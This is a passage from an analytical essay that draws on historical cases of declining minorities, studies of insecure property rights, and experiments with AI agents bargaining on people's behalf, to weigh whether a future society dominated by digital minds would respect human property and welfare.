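Models of conflict show when a stronger side would have reason to keep its promises, and history gives some idea of how often stronger groups have kept them. Many groups have become less useful to their neighbours, or have lost wealth or power relative to them. Some lost everything, while others stayed rich for generations.

### Jewish lenders after the Reformation

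In late medieval Germany, the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated Jewish lending, and moneylending became the main occupation of German Jews. After 1517, Protestant rulers allowed or tolerated Christian lending, while the Catholic Church tightened its ban. Jews therefore lost their protection from Christian competition in Protestant areas but kept it in Catholic ones. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) found that persecution of Jews then rose in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, especially in cities where Jews had already worked as moneylenders.

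Becker and Pascali recorded whether each of 1,298 cities had a pogrom in each century from 1300 to 1700, counting expulsions as well as killings. On average, a city had a 13% chance of a pogrom in a given century. They compared how this likelihood changed in cities that had a Protestant ruler in 1546 and in Catholic cities, which removes permanent differences between cities and trends that affected all of them. Protestant cities became 5.2 percentage points more likely to have a pogrom relative to Catholic ones. This relative increase was 13 points larger in cities where Jews had lent money before the Reformation, and there was hardly any increase in the other cities.

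The pattern was strongest in cities that had Jewish lenders and lived mainly from trade:

| Chance of a pogrom per century | Before the Reformation | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that became Protestant | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Cities that stayed Catholic | 40% | 10% | −30 points |

Most of the gap in these cities comes from Catholic cities becoming safer. Pogroms were becoming rarer across Germany, but Jews in Protestant trading cities did not benefit from the decline.

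The main threat to this inference is that Martin Luther urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel Jews, which might have increased violence in Protestant cities regardless of any change in lending. Becker and Pascali answer that John Calvin accepted interest more readily than Luther and attacked Jews less, yet the shift was generally larger under Calvinist rulers. However, that difference was rarely statistically significant. Luther also attacked Jewish lending in particular, so his readers may have been most hostile in cities that had lenders. The records are also uneven, because chroniclers were more likely to mention a Jewish community when somebody attacked it.

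Jews in Protestant cities became easier to replace at the same time as they became rivals of Christian lenders, so the study can't show which change made them less safe. The difference matters for humans because digital minds might have no use for human bankers but would hardly fear competition from them. If rivalry caused most of the violence, humans far behind digital minds could be safer than humans only slightly behind.

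### Ports that stayed peaceful after their trade declined

Muslims dominated shipping across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth, largely because the pilgrimage to Mecca was also an enormous textile market. Jha (2013) argues in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* that this dominance gave Hindus in Indian ports a lasting reason to live peacefully with Muslims. Hindus could not copy the pilgrimage or steal the Muslims' network of contacts, and Muslim traders could go elsewhere if people mistreated them. Any Muslim could enter the trade, so competition kept prices down and Hindus shared the gains. In 1026 an Afghan Muslim army sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath, but in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted land to a Muslim merchant so that he would settle in the port next to it.

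European competition had ended Muslim dominance of this trade by the early eighteenth century. Jha examined records of Hindu-Muslim riots in 248 towns between 1850 and 1950. The medieval ports had about a fifth as many riots as towns with similar geography and early history, and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. They were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which usually goes with more violence. Between 1950 and 1995 they still had about half as many riots as similar towns.

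In these ports, the peace mostly lasted after a minority lost its special usefulness. Jha attributes this to habits and organisations that grew up around the trade, such as joint businesses, a division of crafts between the communities, and charities that paid for clinics and water supplies open to everyone. Surat, a former port, and Ahmedabad, an inland city less than 140 miles away, have similar proportions of Muslims. In Ahmedabad, Hindus and Muslims had competed for the patronage of rulers instead of trading with each other. More than 324 people died there during the 2002 riots, while a newspaper described Surat as an "oasis of peace".

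Muslim traders might have settled where the locals were already tolerant. Jha checked this using the shape of the coast, which partly determined which towns became ports because medieval ships needed sheltered inlets. The estimates based on natural harbours mostly point the same way but are imprecise: in the full sample, the chance of any riot again falls by an estimated 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 54. Other comparisons are more helpful. The thirteen medieval ports that had silted up by 1901 also had few riots, and ports of the colonial period were no more peaceful than other towns, so continuing trade does not seem to explain the pattern. However, many medieval ports were small, and some riots in small towns may have gone unrecorded.

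Jha's theory implies that wealth, machines, land and skills that others can learn give a minority little lasting protection, because a stronger group can seize or copy them. Human shares and land in a digital economy would be vulnerable in the same way. If digital minds wanted something that only humans could supply, such as human company or human judgements of art, supplying it would be more like the pilgrimage trade, which was hard to seize or copy.

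### England's expulsion of its Jews

The English Crown first protected Jewish lenders, then ruined them and finally expelled them. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama 2010) describes a community of perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 people, in a country of about four million, that by 1200 did almost all lending against bonds. In 1190 attackers massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of debts owed to them. The government responded by requiring officials to keep a copy of every loan record in locked chests. This system, the Exchequer of the Jewry, helped lenders collect their debts, but it also let the king see exactly how much he could take from them.

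In the 1230s, the English king's special taxes on the Jews were usually about £3,000, payable over several years. Henry III then demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244 to fund wars and gifts to his relatives. These taxes ruined some of the largest lenders. Others called in loans early or sold them cheaply to rich courtiers, who took the land of borrowers who defaulted. Knights and smaller landowners came to hate the system, and during a civil war in the 1260s rebels killed Jews in several towns and broke open the chests that held loan records. *A Pound of Flesh for the King* (Garcia 2016) models part of this process, in which lenders who fear expropriation call in their loans early, so credit shrinks even before the king takes anything.

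By 1275 England's Jews had little left to tax. Edward I banned Jewish lending in return for a tax on wool, which brought in far more than taxing Jews did. In 1290 he expelled them, and Parliament granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received. He gained little from the expulsion itself. He took over £20,000 in debts owed to them but never collected most of it.

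Koyama explains the expulsion as a solution to a commitment problem. Edward had a reputation for breaking promises, and Parliament suspected that he would revive Jewish lending as soon as he needed money. He could make a ban on it believable only by expelling the lenders. The Jews had no part in this bargain, and they depended entirely on a protector who had found a better source of revenue. Humans could be in a similar position if one powerful group of digital minds protected them from the rest. That group might give them up for something it wanted more, even if it gained nothing from their property.

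Koyama's account is a narrative without statistical comparisons to support it. The University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* attributes the expulsion partly to long-term changes in Christian attitudes and partly to immediate politics. Koyama replies that religious hostility was much older than the expulsion and so cannot explain its timing. But that hostility could still explain why landowners who resented royal taxation wanted the Jews gone, even though the king had imposed the taxes.

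Losing their wealth made English Jews less safe, because it removed the king's reason to protect them. But they had lost that wealth through expropriation, and having a large fortune had been dangerous too. When Aaron of Lincoln, the richest Jewish lender, died in 1186 with about £100,000, Henry II seized his estate.

### When settlers bought land and when they took it

In North America, the stronger group mainly wanted the weaker group's land. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, model whether settlers and Native American nations traded for land or fought over it. As *The American Conservative* explains, the choice depends on the costs of trading and fighting. Better weapons on one side make fighting more attractive, and land rights that other tribes recognise make a deal easier to reach.

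Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time. According to Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of their article, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, and war became the usual way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. It connects the change with the standing army the United States built up during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Settlers had previously had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, so they had a reason to seek peaceful solutions. Once professional soldiers did the fighting, settlers could gain land while taxpayers paid most of the cost.

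A digital faction that takes human property and leaves others to bear most of the damage would pose the same problem. It would be worse if the faction could send machines to fight.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one country's history and has no comparison group. The settler population, railways, weapons and the kind of land in dispute all changed during the same period. Counting treaties also makes the early years look more peaceful than they were, because nations often signed under threat. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on the terms of these treaties, concludes that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land. Native American nations could therefore lose a great deal without a battle, much as the weaker party does in Nash's model of bargaining with threats. In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with them.

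The case of Native American nations is the most worrying of these for humans, because settlers could use the land without needing its owners. But these nations also lost much of their population to disease and were far from growing richer. Their history shows what can happen to a group that becomes weaker in both relative and absolute terms, and it is less informative about owners who are rich but hold a small share of resources.

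### The British aristocracy

The British landed aristocracy is a better example of rich owners whose share shrank. In the 1870s, fewer than 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and landowners dominated both houses of Parliament. Industry and finance were already producing larger fortunes. Cheap grain from North America then more than halved the price of wheat by the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell too. The House of Lords lost its power to veto laws in 1911. Many families sold their estates over the following decades.

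The state taxed the land, but nobody confiscated it. The top rate of tax on large estates at death rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919. If an estate did not grow and its owners avoided none of the tax, three deaths at 40% would leave the family with about 22% of it. Many owners avoided much of the tax by giving property away early or moving it into trusts, and some of their families are still extremely rich. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England.

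Industrialists had little reason to weaken property law, because it protected their factories too. This supports the argument that rich digital minds would protect human property for fear that seizing it would set a precedent for seizing theirs. But industrialists could also join the landed elite by buying country houses, receiving titles and marrying into old families, whereas digital minds could not become human. Landowners and industrialists also belonged to the same nation, and landowners helped to write its laws during much of their decline. Humans might have little influence over the laws of a digital majority.

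Landowners in Ireland were mostly Protestants with Catholic tenants, and their decline was less peaceful. From 1903 the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling, so even there most owners were paid for their land. But arsonists destroyed more than 200 country houses during the wars of 1919 to 1923. Russian nobles had also been selling land for decades, and they lost the rest without compensation in 1917. Landowners in Britain therefore fared better than these other groups, and their case doesn't show that declining elites usually keep their property.

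### Small minorities with a large share

White farmers in Zimbabwe and South Africa were small minorities that owned a large share of the land. They should have been relatively safe if a large share protects its owners, but in danger if it provokes others.

In 2000, white people were less than 1% of Zimbabwe's population, but about 4,500 mostly white commercial farmers held more than a quarter of the country's land, including much of the best. Colonial governments had reserved this land for white settlers. Zimbabwe's 1980 independence constitution strictly limited compulsory land purchases for ten years. In February 2000, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land. White farmers had supported the draft's opponents. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war and other government supporters began to occupy farms. Parliament,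 where the ruling party held nearly every seat, then amended the existing constitution so that the government no longer had to pay for land it took, only for improvements such as buildings.

The Supreme Court ruled against the seizures, but the government continued them and pressed the chief justice into early retirement. In 2005 another amendment barred owners from challenging the seizures in court. Hundreds of thousands of Black farm workers also lost their jobs or homes, and the economy had shrunk by more than a third by 2008. The collapse had many causes, but the government persisted even when the damage was obvious. Matthew Barnett argues that theft does too much harm to property law to be worthwhile, which would lead us to expect more restraint. His argument fails here because the rulers stayed in power and other people bore most of the losses.

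In South Africa, white people are about 8% of the population. A 2017 government audit found that they owned 72% of individually owned farmland, after a long history of dispossession. The 1996 constitution forbids arbitrary deprivation of property and requires "just and equitable" compensation for expropriation. It also counts land reform as a public purpose, so the state can expropriate land to change who owns it.

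In 2021 the governing African National Congress tried to amend the constitution to say explicitly that compensation could be zero. The amendment needed 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly and got 204. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a party that wanted the state to take custody of all land, voted against it because it did not go far enough. Owners therefore kept their protection partly because supporters of land redistribution disagreed about how to do it.

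In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which allows zero compensation where that would be just and equitable. Its examples include abandoned land and land an owner leaves unused in the hope that its price will rise. The law is very different from sending people to occupy farms, and owners can dispute the amount of compensation in court. Critics fear the law makes larger seizures easier, while its defenders point out that the constitution still limits it.

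Comparing Zimbabwe with South Africa can't show whether a large share of resources helps or hurts its owners. White owners held a large share in both countries, but mass seizures followed only in Zimbabwe, and the countries also differ in their courts, their opposition parties and the size of their cities. Even within Zimbabwe, wealth seems to have both helped and hurt farmers, because it gave them the means to oppose the government, and their opposition gave the government a reason to attack them. The two-thirds vote required to amend the constitution protected owners only where no single party held two thirds of the seats.

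Resentment of a group may depend more on its wealth per head than on its total share of wealth. Suppose eight billion humans live alongside a trillion digital minds. If humans own 10% of all wealth, the figure Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest, the average human owns about 14 times as much as the average digital mind; if they own 0.01%, the average human owns about an eightieth as much. Humans could buy more lawyers and weapons with the larger share, but it could also make them look like a privileged minority, especially if they got rich by owning digital minds. A small share might attract less hostility and still be enough for humans to live very well.

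### Whether governments neglect people they do not need to tax

Oil states offer some evidence on the argument that states serve people because they need them. The political scientist Michael Ross compared oil producers with other countries in *The Oil Curse* (2012) and reported that the oil producers were about 50% more likely to have authoritarian governments. But oil states differ from other countries in many ways. Many are in the Middle East, where authoritarian rule might have lasted without oil.

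Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries with their own past, in some cases over more than a century. In 2011, they reported no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and replied that the harmful effect appears only from about 1980. They attributed this to the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to receive profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. That explanation fits the theory, since only money that reaches the government can replace taxes, but Andersen and Ross proposed it after seeing that the longer record did not show the expected effect.

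These studies measure democracy, which is only indirectly related to how well a government looks after people. Luis Martínez's study of Colombian towns is more relevant because it measures public services. He compared extra money from local taxes with extra money from oil royalties and found that the tax money improved local services more. Officials may have been more attentive to residents when the money came from them. But Colombian towns rely on the national government for much of their law and policing, so the result may not apply to whole states.

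Oil states can still provide for people they don't tax. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one. Citizens of Qatar are only about a tenth of its residents, but the state gives them free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs. Foreign workers do most of the work there and have far fewer rights, which shows that being needed for one's labour is not enough to gain power.

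Qatar's citizens are far outnumbered by foreign workers, but they are safe from that majority because their own group controls the state and can deport foreigners. For Qatar to be a good model for a society of rich humans and working digital minds, humans would need similar control over the digital minds, which would bring moral problems. If digital minds ran the state, humans would be more like Qatari citizens under a government of foreign workers, and no oil state has had such a government.

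### Applying the cases to digital minds

The historical literature overrepresents declining groups that were persecuted, because historians write a great deal about expulsions and massacres and much less about minorities that slowly became less important and got on with their lives. Studies that start from a list of places are more reliable because they include places where nothing happened. Becker and Pascali found recorded killings or expulsions of Jews in only a quarter of the cities in their full sample between 1300 and 1900. But some of the other cities had no Jews, and a group that vanishes completely may leave too few records to be counted. History therefore gives no reliable estimate of the chance that a digital majority would turn on humans.

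The groups in these cases also had similar natural abilities. Protestants could learn to lend money, but Jewish lenders could learn other trades where the law allowed it. German rulers who had expelled Jews often invited them back a few years later because the rulers missed their services. Jews began to live openly in England again in the 1650s. Humans might never regain their usefulness this way if digital minds could do everything better and more cheaply.

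Many threatened groups could leave, and the threat of leaving sometimes protected them. Rulers in central and eastern Europe offered Jews favourable terms to settle while other rulers were driving them out. Henry III saw the value of this option and forbade Jews to leave England. Humans who could move between competing digital states might benefit in the same way, but only if some of those states wanted human residents. Otherwise, humans would need a place that digital minds did not control, and they would probably depend on machines to reach it and survive there.

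Some differences favour humans. Digital minds might not need farmland, and their designers could give them a lasting concern for people, an option no medieval minority had with its neighbours. Humans might also set up shared institutions while digital minds still need humans, as Hindus and Muslims did in the Indian ports when they needed each other. Those institutions helped to keep the peace for more than two centuries after the trade that created them had declined, though a fast digital society would go through two centuries' worth of experience in much less time.

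## Studies of people with insecure rights and of bargaining by AI agents

Most of the groups in the historical cases lost property, rights or lives. The claim that insecurity is bad in itself also covers people who have lost nothing so far. Researchers can test part of that claim by comparing people who might lose their home or family with similar people whom the law protects.

### Children of mothers at risk of deportation

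In 2012 the United States government announced Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). It lets some unauthorised immigrants who arrived as children work legally, and protects them from deportation for two years at a time. Applicants had to be under 31 on 15 June 2012, so a woman born on 14 June 1981 missed the cutoff by two days.

*Protecting unauthorized immigrant mothers improves their children's mental health* (Hainmueller, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) used this cutoff to study families in Oregon. The sample was 5,653 mothers born between 1980 and 1982 who had given birth under an emergency health programme that mainly serves unauthorised immigrants. The government could deport the mothers but not their 8,610 children, who were American citizens. Hainmueller and colleagues counted the children's diagnoses of anxiety disorders, acute stress and adjustment disorder, which is a reaction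 to stress so severe that the child can no longer function normally.

Between 2013 and 2015, about 7.9% of children whose mothers were born just too early for DACA had one of these diagnoses. The rate was 4.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.9) among children whose mothers were born just late enough. The two groups had similar rates before DACA. They also saw doctors about equally often afterwards, so the difference doesn't seem to come from doctors having fewer chances to make a diagnosis. The mother's birthdate made no difference among children whose mothers were citizens or long-term residents and so did not need DACA.

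This is good evidence that DACA helped the children, but why it helped is less certain. DACA also gave their mothers work permits, which may have raised family incomes. Hainmueller and colleagues emphasise relief from the fear of deportation. The fall was clearest for adjustment disorder, which has an identifiable external cause, but lack of money can also be such a cause.

The effect may also be smaller than estimated. Some mothers born after the cutoff never applied for DACA or didn't meet its other conditions, such as having arrived before the age of 16. If only half of the mothers born after the cutoff received protection and the rest were unaffected, DACA must have reduced diagnoses among the protected mothers' children by 8.6 percentage points. That is more than the average rate without DACA, so it is possible only if those children would otherwise have been unusually likely to have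 a diagnosis. Effects in the lower part of the confidence interval are therefore more plausible.

### Land titles in Peru

Between 1996 and 2003 the Peruvian government gave property titles to more than 1.2 million urban households, many of which had been squatting on public land. Field (2007), in *Entitled to Work*, found that after getting titles, households worked longer hours, did more of their work outside the home, and relied more on adults' work and less on children's. Her explanation is that households without titles have to keep somebody at home in case other people move in. For example, a woman who sold cassettes on the streets of Lima left her mother to look after the house.

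An earlier article, *Property Rights, Community Public Goods, and Household Time Allocation* (Field 2004), used a survey of 2,750 households in eight cities, carried out in March 2000 when the programme was about half finished. Officials worked through one neighbourhood at a time, so Field could compare squatters in neighbourhoods they had reached with squatters who were still waiting. The first neighbourhoods might have differed in other ways, such as having more jobs nearby, so she subtracted the corresponding difference among households that had held titles since before the programme.

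Titles made households 36% less likely to keep somebody at home to protect the property. For a typical squatter household with four working-age members, the reduction was 45%. Larger households showed no clear change, presumably because somebody was usually at home anyway. The survey did not record how many hours people spent on guard or whether they had other reasons to stay in, so it doesn't directly measure how much time the titles saved.

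Newly titled households worked 17% more hours on average. The effect was uncertain for the typical household but large for small households that had arrived fairly recently. A household with three working-age members and ten years in the same home worked about 23 more hours a week. Titled households were also 38% more likely to take part in organised activities outside the home, such as sports and religious groups. This is indirect evidence that insecurity had been keeping them at home, since a greater need for money would explain the extra work but not the extra leisure.

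About three quarters of households named security as a benefit of having a title, roughly twice as many as mentioned being able to borrow against the property. Field found that the most common reason people gave for feeling more secure was that titles "give tranquility" and reduce conflicts over land.

A similar study in Argentina found that titles had no effect on income from work. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2005) compared squatter families in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires, where some received titles and others did not because only some of the former landowners accepted the government's compensation. Families with titles invested more in their houses, and their children got a better education. The two results may be compatible, because these squatters had moved in more than twenty years earlier, and Field expects titles to free up less time for households that have lived somewhere longer,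 since their neighbours already help to protect their claim. Without titles, the families in Buenos Aires may have had little need to guard their homes but still have been reluctant to spend money on a house they might lose.

In both the American and the Peruvian study, protection came from a government that kept much power over the people it protected. DACA had to be renewed every two years, and a later government could cancel it. Recipients could not vote, so they could not help remove a government that did so. Republican political theorists would say that recipients were still subject to the government's will. Their children's health still seems to have improved, so the harm probably depended more on how likely deportation seemed than on whether anyone had the power to order it. Laws that a digital majority could repeal might similarly spare humans much of the everyday harm of insecurity,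 as long as people trusted those laws.

### What people give up to stay in control

People who feel safe may still dislike leaving decisions to someone else. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to measure the strength of this dislike separately from any effect on earnings.

In the experiment, one participant could choose a risky project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost her money but made success more likely. She could instead hand both decisions to a second participant, whose interests differed from hers. She had to state the minimum effort she would require from the second participant to give up control. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

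Keeping control and giving it up each amount to a gamble with known chances and payments. Bartling and colleagues later had participants put a cash value on the same gambles with no right to decide attached. A participant who cared only about money would value the two gambles equally, because she had treated them as equal when control was at stake. If she instead valued the gamble she got by keeping control at 100 and the one she got by giving it up at 115, control must have been worth 15 to her. The large majority of participants valued control for its own sake.

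The method doesn't show why people value control. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, distinguish three possible motives: people may enjoy having a choice, enjoy power over others, or dislike others interfering in their own outcomes. They measured these separately in a laboratory experiment and found that dislike of interference explained behaviour best. Later experiments have not settled the question. A replication of the original experiment found no sign that people valued control because they wanted to affect another person or avoid being affected by one. Another experiment linked the value of control to a wish for self-determination, and found that dislike of interference mattered only when people stood to lose something.

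Some people also want to have solved a problem themselves. In *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, about 14% of participants resisted help even when the person offering it could not see them resist. They could not have been trying to send a message, so the experimenters conclude that they wanted the solution to be their own. The article also cites evidence that people refuse to use algorithms that predict much better than they do, unless they can slightly influence the result.

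Whether humans could be satisfied with a small share of the world's wealth depends partly on why they want control. If they mainly dislike interference, they could have most of what they want in a society where digital minds owned nearly everything but left human affairs alone. If they want authorship, they need problems of their own to solve, and 0.01% of a vast economy could provide plenty. Only people who enjoy power over others would need a large share for its own sake, and the experiments provide little evidence of that motive.

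However, participants who gave up control in these experiments knew that someone else would then decide. We cannot infer from their dislike of this how much they would pay to remove a power that its holder was very unlikely to use. The stakes were also small, and people may care much more about who controls their home or country.

### When AI agents bargain for people

Many people may let AI agents make decisions for them, and their fortunes will then depend partly on how good those agents are. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of real products, including cars, electronic devices and houses, with language models as both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew what the product had cost them and tried to get the highest price they could, while buyers had a budget and tried to get the lowest.

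In the baseline sale, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, was both buyer and seller. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the price by 1.1% to 2.1%, while replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered it by 6.9% to 14.1%. A seller's profit could fall by a much larger percentage than the price. If a product cost the seller 80 and a strong agent could sell it for 100, an agent that got 14.1% less would reduce the profit from 20 to about 6.

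Some weaker agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of deals. When buyers had large budgets, several models told the seller how much they could spend, and sometimes then agreed to pay more than the list price. Agents generally got smaller discounts for buyers with larger budgets because they tended to accept the first price they could afford. In bargaining theory, wealth can help people hold out for a better deal, but it had the opposite effect for these buyers.

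No people were involved in these sales, so they can't show whether the losing side would notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a partial answer. In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each of them 100 dollars to spend, and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then bargained over more than 500 of the employees' belongings without consulting the owners again.

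Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent used the same strong model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid 2.45 dollars less when buying. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about 20 dollars. An Opus agent sold one broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while in another run a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for 38. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

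Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked the complete results of the four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

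Anthropic, which ran the market and sells both models, concludes that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. People may also have cared more about which things they got than about a couple of dollars. Participants exchanged goods only according to one of the runs in which every agent was Opus, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent, though they did not know this when they answered the survey. They were also colleagues in a friendly market, and strangers with more at stake might have checked their deals more carefully.

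Newer models have since surpassed those used in both experiments, so the exact price gaps are a poor guide to the future. But the gaps arose because one side had a better agent than the other. In a negotiation over price alone, one side can gain only at the other's expense, so an agent that is excellent by today's standards may do badly against a better one. This is one way falling behind could harm humans even as they grew richer. If they could afford much better agents than they have now, but digital minds could afford better ones still, humans might get worse terms in every negotiation.

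Small, unnoticed losses could add up. If a family bought and sold its entire fortune once a year and lost 2% each time to better negotiators, after 50 years it would have about 36% of what it would otherwise have had. It could still grow richer if its investments did well, and it would have no reason to complain about any single deal. These losses would speed up the leak of capital that Millidge predicts, though families could limit them by trading rarely, comparing several offers and buying at fixed prices.

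### People who feel safe and lose nothing

Families at risk of deportation or eviction know about the danger, and it is substantial. The United States deported roughly 400,000 people in 2012, out of an unauthorised population of about 11 million. Many of those deported had only just crossed the border, so the risk for a settled family was probably well under 4% a year, but high enough for parents to plan around. If a digital majority had a one in a million chance each year of taking human property, few people would keep a relative at home because of it. The studies do not estimate how quickly the effects fade as the danger becomes less likely.

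The families were also mostly poor, and a mother's deportation or the loss of their only home could have ruined them. Much richer humans might worry less about a partial loss.

The experiments with AI agents are about people who lose money without noticing, whereas the republican argument also covers people who lose nothing and feel safe. If a study found that Nora, under a kindly Torvald, was as healthy and happy as a woman with full legal rights, the result would not refute the republican argument, which is about her freedom. It would count against the separate claim that Torvald's power lowers her welfare even when he doesn't use it and she doesn't feel it, but only for someone who thinks welfare consists of things like health, happiness and income. Wolff and de-Shalit count security itself as part of being well off, so they could reply that the study failed to measure the security she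 lacked.

An experiment could test the disagreement more directly by measuring what people would pay to remove someone's power over them when that person had never used it. The power holder would have to remain free to use it, because a secretly disabled power would no longer be unchecked. Participants could then reasonably worry that the power holder would use it in the next round, so their payments would partly be insurance against that. The experiment also could not include people who don't know that anyone has power over them, because they can't pay to remove a power they don't know about.
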